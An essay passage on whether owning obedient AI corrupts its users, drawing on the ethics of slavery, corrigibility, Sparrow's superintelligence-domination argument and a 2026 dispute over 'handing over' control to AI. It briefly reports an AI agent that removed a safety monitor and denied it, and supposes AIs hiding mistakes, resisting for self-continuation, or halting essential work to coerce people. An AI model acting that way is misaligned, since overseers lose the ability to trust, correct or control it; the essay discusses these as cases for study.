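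She still argues that people will own whatever they manufacture, and since nobody should own a being that others can wrong, nobody should manufacture one. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, takes a similar view. *What should AI be to us?* (Ford, 2026) quotes him as arguing that developers "have no right whatsoever" to bring conscious beings into the world. But developers can follow this rule only if they can tell whether a system is such a being. Ford attended a conference of nearly 300 people on AI consciousness in September 2026, where an informal poll found nobody who denied that current AIs might have experiences. People who go to such conferences are more open to the idea than most, but their uncertainty is enough to trouble an owner who wants to be sure his AI is only a tool.

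### Thinking of the people behind the words

Jordan Wales, who teaches philosophy and religion at Hillsdale College, doubts that people can follow Bryson's advice, because they don't fully control how a machine seems to them. *Empathy and Instrumentalization* (Wales, 2020) describes a dilemma for the owner of a machine that seems to be a person. If the owner accepts his empathy for it and uses it anyway, he practises treating apparent persons as instruments, as slaveholders do. If he suppresses the empathy, he practises ignoring signs of personality, which Wales calls mild sociopathy. Cappuccio and colleagues found much the same paradox in companies that sell humanlike robots as property.

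Wales explains the danger through Augustine, the fifth-century bishop and philosopher, who described a form of pride called *superbia*. Someone with this vice seeks satisfaction in himself and so values everything by its use to him. Augustine observed that people often pay more for a horse than for a servant, and more for a jewel than for a maid. An AI companion seems to offer the best thing in creation, a person capable of love, but its makers design it to suit its buyer. Wales thinks owners will get used to judging personalities by how well they serve, until a friend who disappoints them seems like a faulty device.

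This differs from Kant's worry about the dog because the companion's owner doesn't have to do anything harsh. He could be affectionate to it every day and still learn to expect personalities to fit his wishes. So Wales is one of the few writers whose argument covers courteous command. The argument applies better to companions than to office assistants, though, because someone who asks for a spreadsheet isn't judging a personality unless the assistant's manner has become part of what he wants.

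Wales's remedy starts from the fact that engineers train these systems on emails, messages, books and other traces of real people. When a machine's words move a user, he is therefore responding at a distance to human beings. Augustine taught that people should "refer" their enjoyment of created things to God, who made them, and Wales similarly asks users to refer their empathy to the unknown people whose words shaped the machine. The user can keep his first reaction and add a grateful thought of those people, and with practice the two may become one habit.

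Mois Navon, who studies Jewish philosophy at Bar-Ilan University, calls this "utterly impractical" in *The Virtuous Servant Owner* (2021). He says that even in religion, only the truly devout manage to direct their thoughts this way. Wales elsewhere compares the user to someone who thinks of the baker while eating a cookie, but Navon thinks it would be more like trying to think about a child's parents while playing with the child.

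Navon is probably right that few people would do this all day, and Wales admits that his proposal may seem contrived. But the comparison with a child is unfair to Wales. A child is hard to look past because the child is somebody and deserves the attention, whereas Navon agrees with Wales that there is nobody in the machine. People sometimes think of the author while reading a book, and someone who gets good advice from a chatbot about pruning roses could occasionally remember that gardeners worked it out.

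The habit would help most with contempt for other people's work and with the illusion of mastery that worried Sabl, since it would remind the user that he is relying on people who know more than he does. It might even make him less inclined to be cruel. It would help less with flattery, because an assistant's eagerness to please comes partly from the training a company gives it after it has learned from human writing, and a business decision might therefore be behind a compliment. Gratitude also wouldn't reduce the number of orders a user gives or make the assistant refuse more of them.

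### Maimonides and the virtuous owner

Navon proposes that people treat social robots as servants and be good masters to them. By social robots he means "mindless humanoids", which behave like people but have no consciousness. He wants to keep owners from losing their virtue by abusing something so humanlike, or losing their sense of what a real relationship is by loving it.

He takes his model from the medieval Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides. Maimonides writes in his code that the law permits a master to work a heathen slave relentlessly, but that a virtuous and wise master should treat him better. The master should not overburden the slave, and should give him some of every dish he eats himself. Maimonides adds that the sages used to feed their slaves before they ate. The master must not disgrace the slave by blows or words, since the law gave him the slave "to servitude, not to disgrace".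 He should speak calmly and listen to the slave's complaints.

Maimonides gives several reasons for treating a slave mercifully, and Navon points out that some of them don't depend on the slave's worth. When Job says that the same God formed him and his servant in the womb, he appeals to something no robot shares. But Maimonides also gives reasons that apply whatever the servant is: Abraham's descendants are merciful; people should imitate God, whose mercies are "over all His works"; and whoever shows mercy will receive it. Navon suggests that "works" might even include humanoids. A robot doesn't eat, but its owner can say "please" and "thank you", keep his voice down and never hit it.

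Navon has to explain Sophia Auld, who began as the kind of mistress he recommends. He argues that owning a slave did not by itself corrupt her. In his account, she became cruel when she accepted her society's view that she must treat a slave as less than human and subdue him by force, and the owner of a machine that already obeys has no need to subdue it. This is a fair reading of her case, because self-justification did much to corrupt her. It fits Captain Anthony less well, because he lost his patience by acting with impunity, as the owner of an obedient machine also can.

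Navon quotes a sharper objection from L. F. Miller, who writes that people should not treat the world "as a place in which your will is absolute". Navon answers that Kant allowed servants as long as their masters treated them with dignity. But Kant was describing servants who agreed to serve and could leave, as Navon himself explains, so their masters' will over them was never absolute. An owner's will over his robot is absolute even when he is polite to it.

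The proposal does much better on this point when Navon discusses the robot's design. Since a good master listens to complaints, he says, the robot must be able to make them. He imagines an owner screaming abuse while his robot calmly objects and declines to comply. Navon argues that the owner can't act as an immoral slaveowner toward such a robot, because a slave would cower instead of objecting. This addresses unaccountable power directly, though an owner who can switch off the objections regains that power. It could also address flattery if the robot objected to bad reasoning as well as bad language. But the design works by making the robot less servile, so it supports the corruption argument more than it answers it.

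### Reviving the slave's status

The philosopher David Gunkel calls proposals to treat robots as slaves "Slavery 2.0", and argues that reviving the legal status of slaves would cause more and worse problems than it solved. He sees the appeal, since a social robot seems to be neither quite a person nor quite a thing, much like Roman slaves, whom the law counted as property but masters relied on to run businesses. But he thinks that offering slavery as a general solution also imposes one culture's institution on others and risks repeating the injustices of colonialism.

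Gunkel also argues that comparing robots to slaves fails in practice. Navon gives the example of criminal responsibility, which Jewish, Roman and American law all assigned to slaves, whereas punishing a robot is pointless if nothing matters to it. Navon replies that a metaphor compares things only in certain respects. Electrical engineers long called one device the "master" and another the "slave" without thinking that either could be responsible for a crime.

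That is a good answer about punishment, but Navon can't use it against every objection, because his own proposal depends on the history of slavery. He wants the word "slave" to repel the owner. If the owner catches himself treating the robot as a friend, he is supposed to remember that a friend he owned would be a slave, and conclude with relief that it is only a machine. This is why Navon welcomes the discomfort when other critics object that the word humanises the robot and turns its user into a slaveowner. Yet he then recommends the milder word "servant", which would cause much less discomfort. And some owners would enjoy the word "slave" rather than be repelled by it, such as the one who buys black robot butlers because he likes to have them wait on him.

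### Who would otherwise have served

Even if obedient machines do some harm to their owners, replacing human servants with them could still reduce the total harm that mastery does. In the *Politics*, Aristotle imagines shuttles that weave by themselves and picks that play the lyre, and says that masters would then have no need of slaves. Navon expects robots to remove any advantage in owning people.

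Bryson cites a historian who found servants in about 30 percent of households in British villages between 1574 and 1821, when cooking and cleaning for even a moderately sized family could take two people twelve hours a day. Much later, Virginia Woolf paid her live-in servants about one percent of her £4,000 income. Bryson thinks the trouble with human servants is that they have their own goals and deserve to be able to pursue them. People who live together as unequals are open to frustration and exploitation. A washing machine spares everyone in the house, including the employer, from this.

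Machines don't always replace servants, however. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, did the slow work of separating cotton fibre from seed. This made it profitable to grow far more cotton, which slaves still had to pick, and the number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Aristotle's shuttles would have done the weaver's whole job, but the gin did only part of a job, which increased demand for people to do the rest. AI could have either effect, depending on how much human work it still needs.

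It also matters who the machine replaces. Replacing a maid who can't afford to leave takes away her employer's opportunity to bully her, but replacing a secretary who could resign takes away someone who would have told her employer when he was being unreasonable. Most people who use an AI assistant never had a maid or a secretary, so the assistant may be their first experience of having someone, or something, always ready to obey them.

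Replacing human servants with AI therefore doesn't reduce cruelty, contempt, flattery or unaccountable power in the user's dealings with the machine. It matters to the last premise of the corruption argument, that some alternative to servile AI is less corrupting or better overall. That premise is false when the realistic alternative is a badly paid human who can't say no. But if the user would otherwise do the job themselves or ask a colleague, AI doesn't replace a servant and this benefit disappears.

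### Manners toward machines

The usual practical advice is to be polite. In *Does Claude Feel The Whip?*, an essay in Noema magazine, Yaniv Regev (2026) argues that users should be polite for their own sake. The essay begins with BadClaude, a program that lets people crack an animated whip across the window of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Each crack interrupts Claude with an order to work faster, and the program calls it "clanker", a slur for robots. A day after a video of BadClaude spread online, somebody released GoodClaude, which cheers the assistant on. Regev laughed at the whip, then was disturbed by it out of concern for people rather than Claude.

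Regev thinks people are bad at keeping their habits separate. He gives the example of children who learn to swear with their friends at recess and later swear by accident at the dinner table. He also mentions the murderer Jeffrey Dahmer, who impaled a dog's head on a stake years before he killed anyone. Regev concedes that the one act didn't cause the other, and the example fits just as well if Dahmer was cruel from the start. Swearing is a better example because it is an ordinary habit, but the children in Hiniker's study mostly didn't use their new word with strangers.

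Regev answers the comparison with video games by arguing that a player has no relationship with a character he runs over, while people have a rapport with AI because they ask it to draft their apologies and listen to their late-night confessions. If that is right, the risk varies by user. A programmer who whips Claude through a slow task may feel little more for it than for a slow computer, whereas someone who has confided in it for a year would be mistreating a confidant.

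Politeness works against cruelty, and against contempt when the machine resembles people whom others despise. It can also be practice in patience. But Regev reports that some users say "please" in case of a robot uprising, and those users are practising only caution. Politeness doesn't reduce flattery. It also doesn't limit the user's power, since the assistant would have obeyed without the "please".

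That last problem is clearest in features designed for children. In 2018 Amazon gave its Alexa assistant a setting that thanked children for asking nicely, and Google introduced a similar feature called Pretty Please. Both reward a child for saying "please", but the assistant still obeys a child who leaves it out. The word may become automatic, which parents would welcome, and younger siblings may copy it, as Jefferson's theory of imitation predicts. Between people, though, "please" acknowledges that the other person could say no. A child who says it only to something that always complies learns the word without that meaning. Making the assistant wait for the word wouldn't help much, because it would still always comply once the child said it.

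### A servant that can leave

According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the two models can end a conversation when a user persists in abuse or harmful requests after they have repeatedly tried to redirect the user. Anthropic tells them not to do so if someone might be in imminent danger. The company developed the feature mainly out of concern for AI welfare. It was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but Claude Opus 4 had shown "a pattern of apparent distress" in tests with users who wanted harmful content, and letting it leave took little effort. Anthropic also mentioned a wider relevance to alignment and safeguards, but did not discuss the character of abusive users.

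Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) has since announced a rule against abuse of its models, effective 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reported that the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing, so occasional use of the BadClaude whip would probably not break it. In *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*, Harkness (2026) raises a worry close to Bryson's, that such a rule encourages people to see the machine as human.

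Davies (2026), in *sticks and stones and chatbots*, asks why it is possible to be cruel to Claude at all. He says that how Claude processes an insult is a design choice, so Anthropic could tell it that words can never hurt it, and that it would be unethical not to if the company really thinks Claude might have feelings. It is far from certain that an instruction could change what a model feels, if it feels anything. If it could, Claude's interests would give Anthropic no reason to let it walk away from insults. But the corruption argument would give the company more reason than before, because a user could abuse an assistant that never minded for as long as he liked. A company that cared about its users' characters would therefore want a servant that objects, rather than Petersen's contented servant, which it might build if it cared only about Claude's welfare.

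Claude's power to leave a conversation does little to protect users' characters. It gives cruelty a consequence, which Captain Anthony's slaves could not do, and makes the user slightly more accountable. But the user can immediately start a new chat, or edit his earlier messages and carry on. A rude customer can't get a waiter back so easily after he walks out. The feature also does nothing for the great majority of users, who never abuse Claude but may be getting flattery and obedience from it every day. An assistant that remembered a quarrel and expected an apology would teach patience better, though many people would resent having to apologise to a machine that may not have minded.

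## Permanent command of a superintelligence

Today's AI assistants draft letters and answer questions, and the companies that run them can withdraw them at any time. A superintelligence would be better than its owner at nearly everything. If its makers also built it to want to serve and never intended to free it, it would be unlike any servant Jefferson or Douglass knew. Some of these differences strengthen the corruption argument, and others weaken it.

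### A servant abler than its master

Slaveholders told themselves that they were wiser than the people they owned. Nobody could sensibly believe they were wiser than a superintelligence, so its owner would have less excuse for contempt. But ability hasn't usually protected servants from their masters. Wealthy Romans owned their doctors and their children's tutors. The Ottoman sultan Suleiman let his slave and close friend Ibrahim Pasha run the empire for thirteen years, and must have respected him. But Suleiman never had to answer to Ibrahim, and in 1536 he had him strangled.

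An AI's superior ability makes its owner's idleness and dependence much worse. A planter could see whether his slaves had picked the cotton, but someone who asks a superintelligence to redesign a country's taxes can't check the result without help, and the most capable help would come from the same system. After a few decades, perhaps nobody would be left who had practice making such decisions. The owner would choose among proposals he didn't understand, yet he would still feel in charge because whatever he approved would happen.

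### A training in cruelty

The owner of a superintelligence that wants to serve wouldn't have to force it to obey. He would also meet no opposition, like the husband in Mill's account whose wife adores him.

Sabl imagines a similar machine, a computer that can reason but has no initiative or spirit, so it can neither rebel nor assert its rights. Aristotle described the peoples of Asia as intelligent but lacking spirit. Sabl calls this nonsense as a description of any human beings, but he thinks one could respectably argue that such a machine would be a natural slave.

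Sabl uses David Hume to show why people might think they owed such a machine nothing. Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought we should treat them humanely, but that we would owe them no justice and they would have no rights against us. In Hume's view, people accept rules of justice because they need one another's restraint, and nobody needs restraint from a creature that can't fight back. Hume added that Europeans had been too ready to imagine themselves in this position toward the people they called Indians, and had dropped all restraints of justice and even of humanity.

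Sabl also quotes Douglass, who at sixteen fought Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking slaves. Covey never whipped him again. Douglass concluded that human nature "cannot honor a helpless man, although it can pity him", and that even the pity doesn't last if the man shows no sign of power. Hume was describing what people owe to the powerless. Douglass's remark about how people feel toward them matters more for the corruption argument, because it implies that a kind master's pity will run out if his servant never stands up to him.

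Both passages are about beings who already exist, and Sabl argues that creating such beings on purpose would be quite different. The machine would understand arguments about justice and know that people ought to treat it at least as well as a child. It might occasionally mention this as a fact, but its owners would ignore it because they had deliberately made it unable to insist. They would give it dull jobs when it would rather be "composing symphonies or discussing Aristotle". Sabl calls this "a training in cruelty" and thinks it would corrupt us more than cruelty to animals does, because the victim can reason.

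Much of this argument depends on the machine wanting to do something else. If it doesn't, its owner isn't overriding its wishes when he gives it a task. If it also never claims to deserve better treatment, he doesn't have to learn to ignore such claims. Petersen's contented laundry robot would not train anyone in cruelty, however intelligent it was. Bales and Schwitzgebel could still object on the robot's behalf, and Chomanski could still call its designers manipulative, but neither objection shows that the owner becomes crueller.

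The owner may not know whether his machine wants only to serve or has other wishes it can't express, because it would behave the same way in either case. Frederick Douglass was astonished to meet people who took slaves' singing as evidence that they were happy, since he thought they sang most when they were most unhappy. An owner who is content never to find out is a little like those people, even if his machine was happy all along.

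### Permanence and scale

Aristotle proposed that masters offer their slaves freedom as a reward. Sabl reports Nicholas Smith's argument that this fits badly with Aristotle's defence of slavery. Aristotle thought natural slaves needed a master because they lacked reason, but a slave who learns to reason from his master no longer needs one. Aristotle's defence therefore justifies, at most, making someone a slave, not keeping him one. A master who expects to free his slave also has to think of him as a future neighbour, which may improve the master's behaviour. The permanent owner of a superintelligence doesn't have this reason to behave well.

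Someone who permanently commands a superintelligence has no reason to fear trading places with it, as Jefferson feared masters and slaves might. This is partly good, because fear made slaveholders harsher. After Nat Turner's rebellion, for example, Virginia forbade black people to preach. But permanence also means that the effects of command keep building up. If being obeyed makes each generation slightly less patient, and children copy their parents, the change could be large after a century even though nobody noticed it in any one year. Permanence therefore makes the corruption argument much stronger, but only if command corrupts people in the first place.

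The scale of this command changes the corruption argument more than its permanence does. Jefferson needed overseers to control the people he owned, and tyrants have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom might stall. A superintelligence could replace them all, letting one person govern millions without needing anyone else to carry out his orders. He would be commanding people through the machine, so what Jefferson and Douglass said about power over human beings would apply to him directly, and it would hardly matter to the argument whether the machine felt anything.

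### Three ways to command the same system

Imagine a dry city whose engineers want to dam a river. The reservoir would flood a valley where 3,000 people live. A superintelligence can plan and build the dam and move the villagers, and it will willingly do whatever the person or body in command decides.

Suppose one man permanently commands a superintelligence. He approves a dam, though the system warns him that some of the older villagers in the valley will not survive being moved, and by spring the valley is empty. When one of the villagers insults him in public, he has the system lock her up, so no police officer has to agree to it. He never has to control his temper or learn how to govern. To justify the removal to himself, he decides that the villagers were backward and are better off elsewhere, and his children and courtiers learn to talk about them the same way.

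Suppose that every household has its own system, all equally able, and that the systems protect their owners from one another. The city can't flood the valley unless the valley's families agree to sell. The systems bargain for a month and settle on a smaller reservoir upstream, where nobody lives. This is a much better result, but no one from the city has ever spoken to anyone from the valley, because the systems did all the arguing. A ten-year-old boy in one of the houses has never had to wait for anything. His parents remember having to wait, but they find it easier to let the system look after him. And if only the husband in a house commands its system, he has more power over his wife than any husband Mill described.

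Finally, suppose an elected water authority commands the system under law. The authority has to publish its plan and hear the villagers' objections. A court rejects the plan because the compensation is too low, and the authority tries again. After three years it floods the valley, although most of the villagers still object. No official could have ordered this in a fit of temper, and all the officials have to answer to the voters. But the villagers are a small minority, and the city's voters have learned how easily they can outvote them. Since the system's plans are nearly always good, fewer people come to the hearings each year.

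| Source of harm | One ruler | Every household | Public body under law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked passion | Strong, since nobody can refuse or punish him | Weak between households, stronger within them | Weak, because of delay and review |
| Imitation | His heirs and courtiers copy him | Strong, since every child sees adults being obeyed | Citizens may copy officials' attitudes |
| Idleness | He never learns to govern | Strong and nearly universal | Citizens leave public business to the system |
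| Self-justification | Strong, since he wrongs people | Weak, unless the system can be wronged | A majority excuses what it does to a minority |
| Contempt for equals' rights | Strong, since he has no equals | Weak, since all have the same power | Depends on how well the law protects minorities |

If the system might be a moral patient, self-justification becomes a danger in all three cases. Everyone who benefited from its work would have Mrs Auld's motive for deciding that the system didn't matter morally. The danger would be especially great if every household had one, because almost everyone would have a stake in the answer.

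A superintelligence that obeys one person mainly endangers everybody else, and it could do terrible harm within days. Giving each household its own obedient system is a good defence against a tyrant, but it mainly endangers the users themselves, who would be the whole population. The harm would come so slowly that they might not notice it, and they would have nobody to compare themselves with, whereas Tocqueville could compare slaveholding Kentucky with free Ohio across the river.

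A public body reduces the first danger and perhaps some of the second, but only while other people can enforce the law against that body. If the system also runs the police, an official could order it to ignore the courts. To prevent this, its builders would have to make it refuse officials' unlawful orders.

### Power and moral development

In debates about AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), some people worry that an obedient superintelligence would give its owners power faster than they could learn to use it. People usually learn restraint slowly, from others who can oppose them. A woman who becomes head of a firm after twenty years has been told "no" many times. Someone who suddenly gets command of a superintelligence has the same temper he had the week before, but he no longer faces consequences for losing it.

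He could also ask the system to change him. He might have it remove his tendency to worry and then, feeling more confident, give it bolder instructions and ask for further changes. Each step could seem sensible to the person he had become. If his friends made the same changes, no one could tell him how much he had changed.

One reply is that a superintelligence could restrain its master by advising him well. It could warn the man with the dam about the old people in the valley, remind him of what he used to say about mercy, and argue with him better than any minister could. It could also point out where a series of changes to his own mind was leading. Unlike a minister, it would have no career to protect by keeping quiet.

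Seneca was tutor and then adviser to Nero, who became emperor at sixteen, and wrote him an essay in praise of mercy. The first years of Nero's reign had a good reputation, and historians often give Seneca some of the credit. But in AD 59 Nero had his mother killed, and Tacitus reports that people blamed Seneca for writing the letter that justified it to the Senate. Six years later Nero ordered Seneca to kill himself. Seneca's advice seems to have worked for as long as Nero was willing to listen, but after that Nero used his talent mainly to make excuses.

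A superintelligence built to obey would write the same letter if its master asked for it, even though it would not need to fear him. He might also choose an adviser that seldom criticised him, since people in Cheng's experiments preferred flattering replies. Designers could take away that choice by making the system state its strongest objection and then wait a week before doing anything irreversible. This would prevent many mistakes caused by ignorance or haste, but it would not stop a ruler who understood the objection and didn't care.

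Advice from a superintelligence could also be too effective. If the system can predict which sentence will change the man's mind about the dam, and chooses it for that reason, he may no longer be making the decision. He would be in command only in name, even though the villagers would be glad of the result.

### Whether people would be the masters

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people living with a superintelligence would be its slaves, however well it treated them. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers might "keep us as pets". Many researchers who fear superintelligence hope to make it friendly, but Sparrow answers that people kept by a kind owner would still be pets.

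He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one agent dominates another if it can interfere without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A government can make laws without dominating its citizens, because they can contest what it does and, if necessary, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so even if it never interfered with us, we would be free only as long as it chose to leave us alone.

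Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would dominate us even if people made the decisions and it only carried them out. It would obey only because it wanted to, and it could harm us if it wanted to, even if it never did want to. We would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm us. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that a machine with that limit would count as an agent. If its designers fixed its wishes permanently, they would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for us.

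If Sparrow is right, people who thought they had permanent command of a superintelligence would be in the position of Hume's helpless species. He expects them to acquire a servant's vices rather than a master's. People who depend on a superior's goodwill learn to guess what he wants and avoid annoying him, and they can't look him in the eye as free citizens can with one another. Sparrow thinks people may try to please AI as dogs try to please their owners. Kant's view that an arrogant man would grovel if his luck turned suggests that the same person could have both sets of vices.

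This prediction is plausible only if people suspect that the system's goodwill might not last, because those who trusted it completely would have no reason to flatter it. Sparrow's standard for freedom is also very demanding. An army could seize power from civilians if all its soldiers wanted to, but we don't usually say that every army dominates the country it defends. Sparrow could answer that soldiers disagree with one another and have families among the civilians, so a coup would be difficult even if some of them wanted one. A superintelligence may have no similar restraints.

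It therefore matters whether anything besides the system's own wishes limits what it can do. If it reliably accepted correction, people would have some control over it, but the few able to correct it would then dominate everyone else, like the man who flooded the valley. On Pettit's account, the water authority is therefore better, because the villagers can at least contest its orders in court.

Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom gives people a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. Halting it would avoid the dangers of becoming either the system's master or its pet. It would also mean giving up whatever cures and wealth a superintelligence could produce, and it would work only if every capable country and company stopped.

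### Obedience as a stage

Alternatively, people could make AI obedient only until they have good reason to trust it. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* predicts that the first dangerous AI will have learned to predict text, then to answer questions, and then to act as a programmer or office worker. Nobody can be sure what goals this training will produce, and people can fix them afterwards only if the AI is corrigible.

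The researcher Max Harms has a more radical proposal, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. Harms would train an AI to have no moral values and only one objective, deferring to human control. He thinks current training rewards models for staying in operation and acquiring resources, whatever other goals their developers intend. An AI with no values of its own would have nothing to protect from correction. It would also be about as servile as an AI could be, and would help flood the valley or save it, depending on its orders.

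Supporters of corrigibility often hope that an obedient AI could help people work out how to build one they can trust to act on its own. On this view, the period of obedience is temporary, like childhood. Aristotle thought masters rule slaves mainly for the master's benefit, while parents rule children for the children's benefit. Channing exempted parents from his claim that absolute power corrupts. Parents also know their children will grow up and have opinions about how they were raised, and someone who commanded an AI only temporarily might be more careful for the same reason.

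But children grow up whether or not their parents are ready, whereas the owner of an AI decides when its childhood ends. He has an obvious motive to put this off, much as St. Clare put off freeing Tom. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1834, the law required many former slaves to keep working for their old masters as "apprentices" for up to six years, supposedly to prepare them for freedom. Many masters used the time to get more unpaid work, and after a public campaign the scheme ended two years early.

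The law at least set a date for the apprentices' release. A date would make little sense for a superintelligence, because it might still be dangerous when that date came. It would be better to agree in advance on tests it had to pass, and to have them judged by people who didn't profit from its work. Even if it passed, the judges would have good reason to hesitate, because they might not be able to reverse their decision.

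The comparison also fails at the end of childhood, because a child grows up to be roughly its parents' equal, while a superintelligence would be far more powerful than the people who released it. By Sparrow's argument, they would then be its pets. Temporary obedience may be better for the owner's character than permanent obedience, but it is worth choosing only if people can find a safe way to end it.

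### Refusal without resistance

Accepting correction is different from doing whatever one is told. An AI could refuse to plan the villagers' removal and still let engineers inspect it, retrain it or switch it off. Another could carry out every order but hide its mistakes from its overseers. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Such an agent may still be working hard at its user's task.

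Designers could therefore build an AI that acts as a conscientious objector. It could decline an order and explain why, but it would not lie, escape or interfere with its own retraining. Its user would sometimes have to accept a refusal, which Captain Anthony never had to do with his slaves. Schwitzgebel would still object if the AI had humanlike standing, because he thinks such an AI should be able to rebel.

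A mistaken refusal is usually less dangerous than a mistaken action, because people can do the job another way while they find out what went wrong. This is no longer true once they can't manage without the system. If it ran a city's water supply and nobody else knew how to, it could force the city to give in by stopping work. Letting a superintelligence refuse is safe only if people keep enough skill to do without it for a while. They also need that skill to avoid becoming like Hegel's dependent lord.

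An owner could also overcome a refusal by retraining the AI until it agreed. The man who commands everything would do this the first time it refused to flood the valley. The freedom to refuse protects people only if those who give the AI its orders can't also change its values. Ordinary users are already limited in roughly this way, because a company trains the AI they use. The company's leaders can both give orders and retrain the AI, so restraining them would take a law or some other outside check.

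### Company positions and the dispute of November 2026

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, it revised the document and made "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

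In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says that a model that follows instructions only literally is not much use in situations its users didn't foresee. But OpenAI thinks that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it, but the decision is his. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the new rules also require the model to support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, and to say so when it disagrees with their decisions.

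OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, but a model that did would not be completely servile. It would refuse to cross OpenAI's boundaries, and Constantin reports that it is also not supposed to tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Within those boundaries, it would advise its user and then usually do as he asked. That seems right for an angry email, which an adult is entitled to send, but it would be disastrous in the case of the man with the dam, unless one of the boundaries stopped him. How much an AI should defer to someone depends largely on how much harm he could do to other people.

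Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* "the final authority on our vision for Claude", though it adds that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Anthropic announced the current approach in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), where it warned that Claude might not always live up to these ideals. A spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine oversight, as Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. This rules out resisting oversight, but it doesn't require Claude to obey every order.

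The same report started a public dispute about whether people should give up command altogether. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. She also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

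Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it do particular tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). But *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that he did not address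 his earlier remarks, and *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that readers can reasonably infer from his writing that he supports a handover.

Many people who expect a handover don't want one. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, calls the expectation a "silent consensus". In a lecture described in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026), he said that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI lab told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't their preferred outcome, but was much better than everybody dying. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that is less bad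 than a handover.

A handover would keep people from being corrupted by commanding, since they would no longer command anything, but they would then be living under someone else's decisions. Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that even a good despot stunts his subjects' ability to think and act for themselves. Keeping "human control" is not an adequate answer either, because the phrase covers both the water authority and the man who floods the valley. Amodei's mention of democratic processes is more specific, and suggests control by something like the water authority.

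His distinction between governing and doing tasks is harder to apply. The water authority might sensibly let the system decide when to open the dam's gates in a flood, because lives depend on speed and the system decides better. It might then let the system set the price of water, and later decide where the next reservoir should go. Each of these decisions could seem like a task, but together they are most of what the authority was elected to do. To remain in charge, its members would have to keep making some of them themselves, including a few the system would make better.
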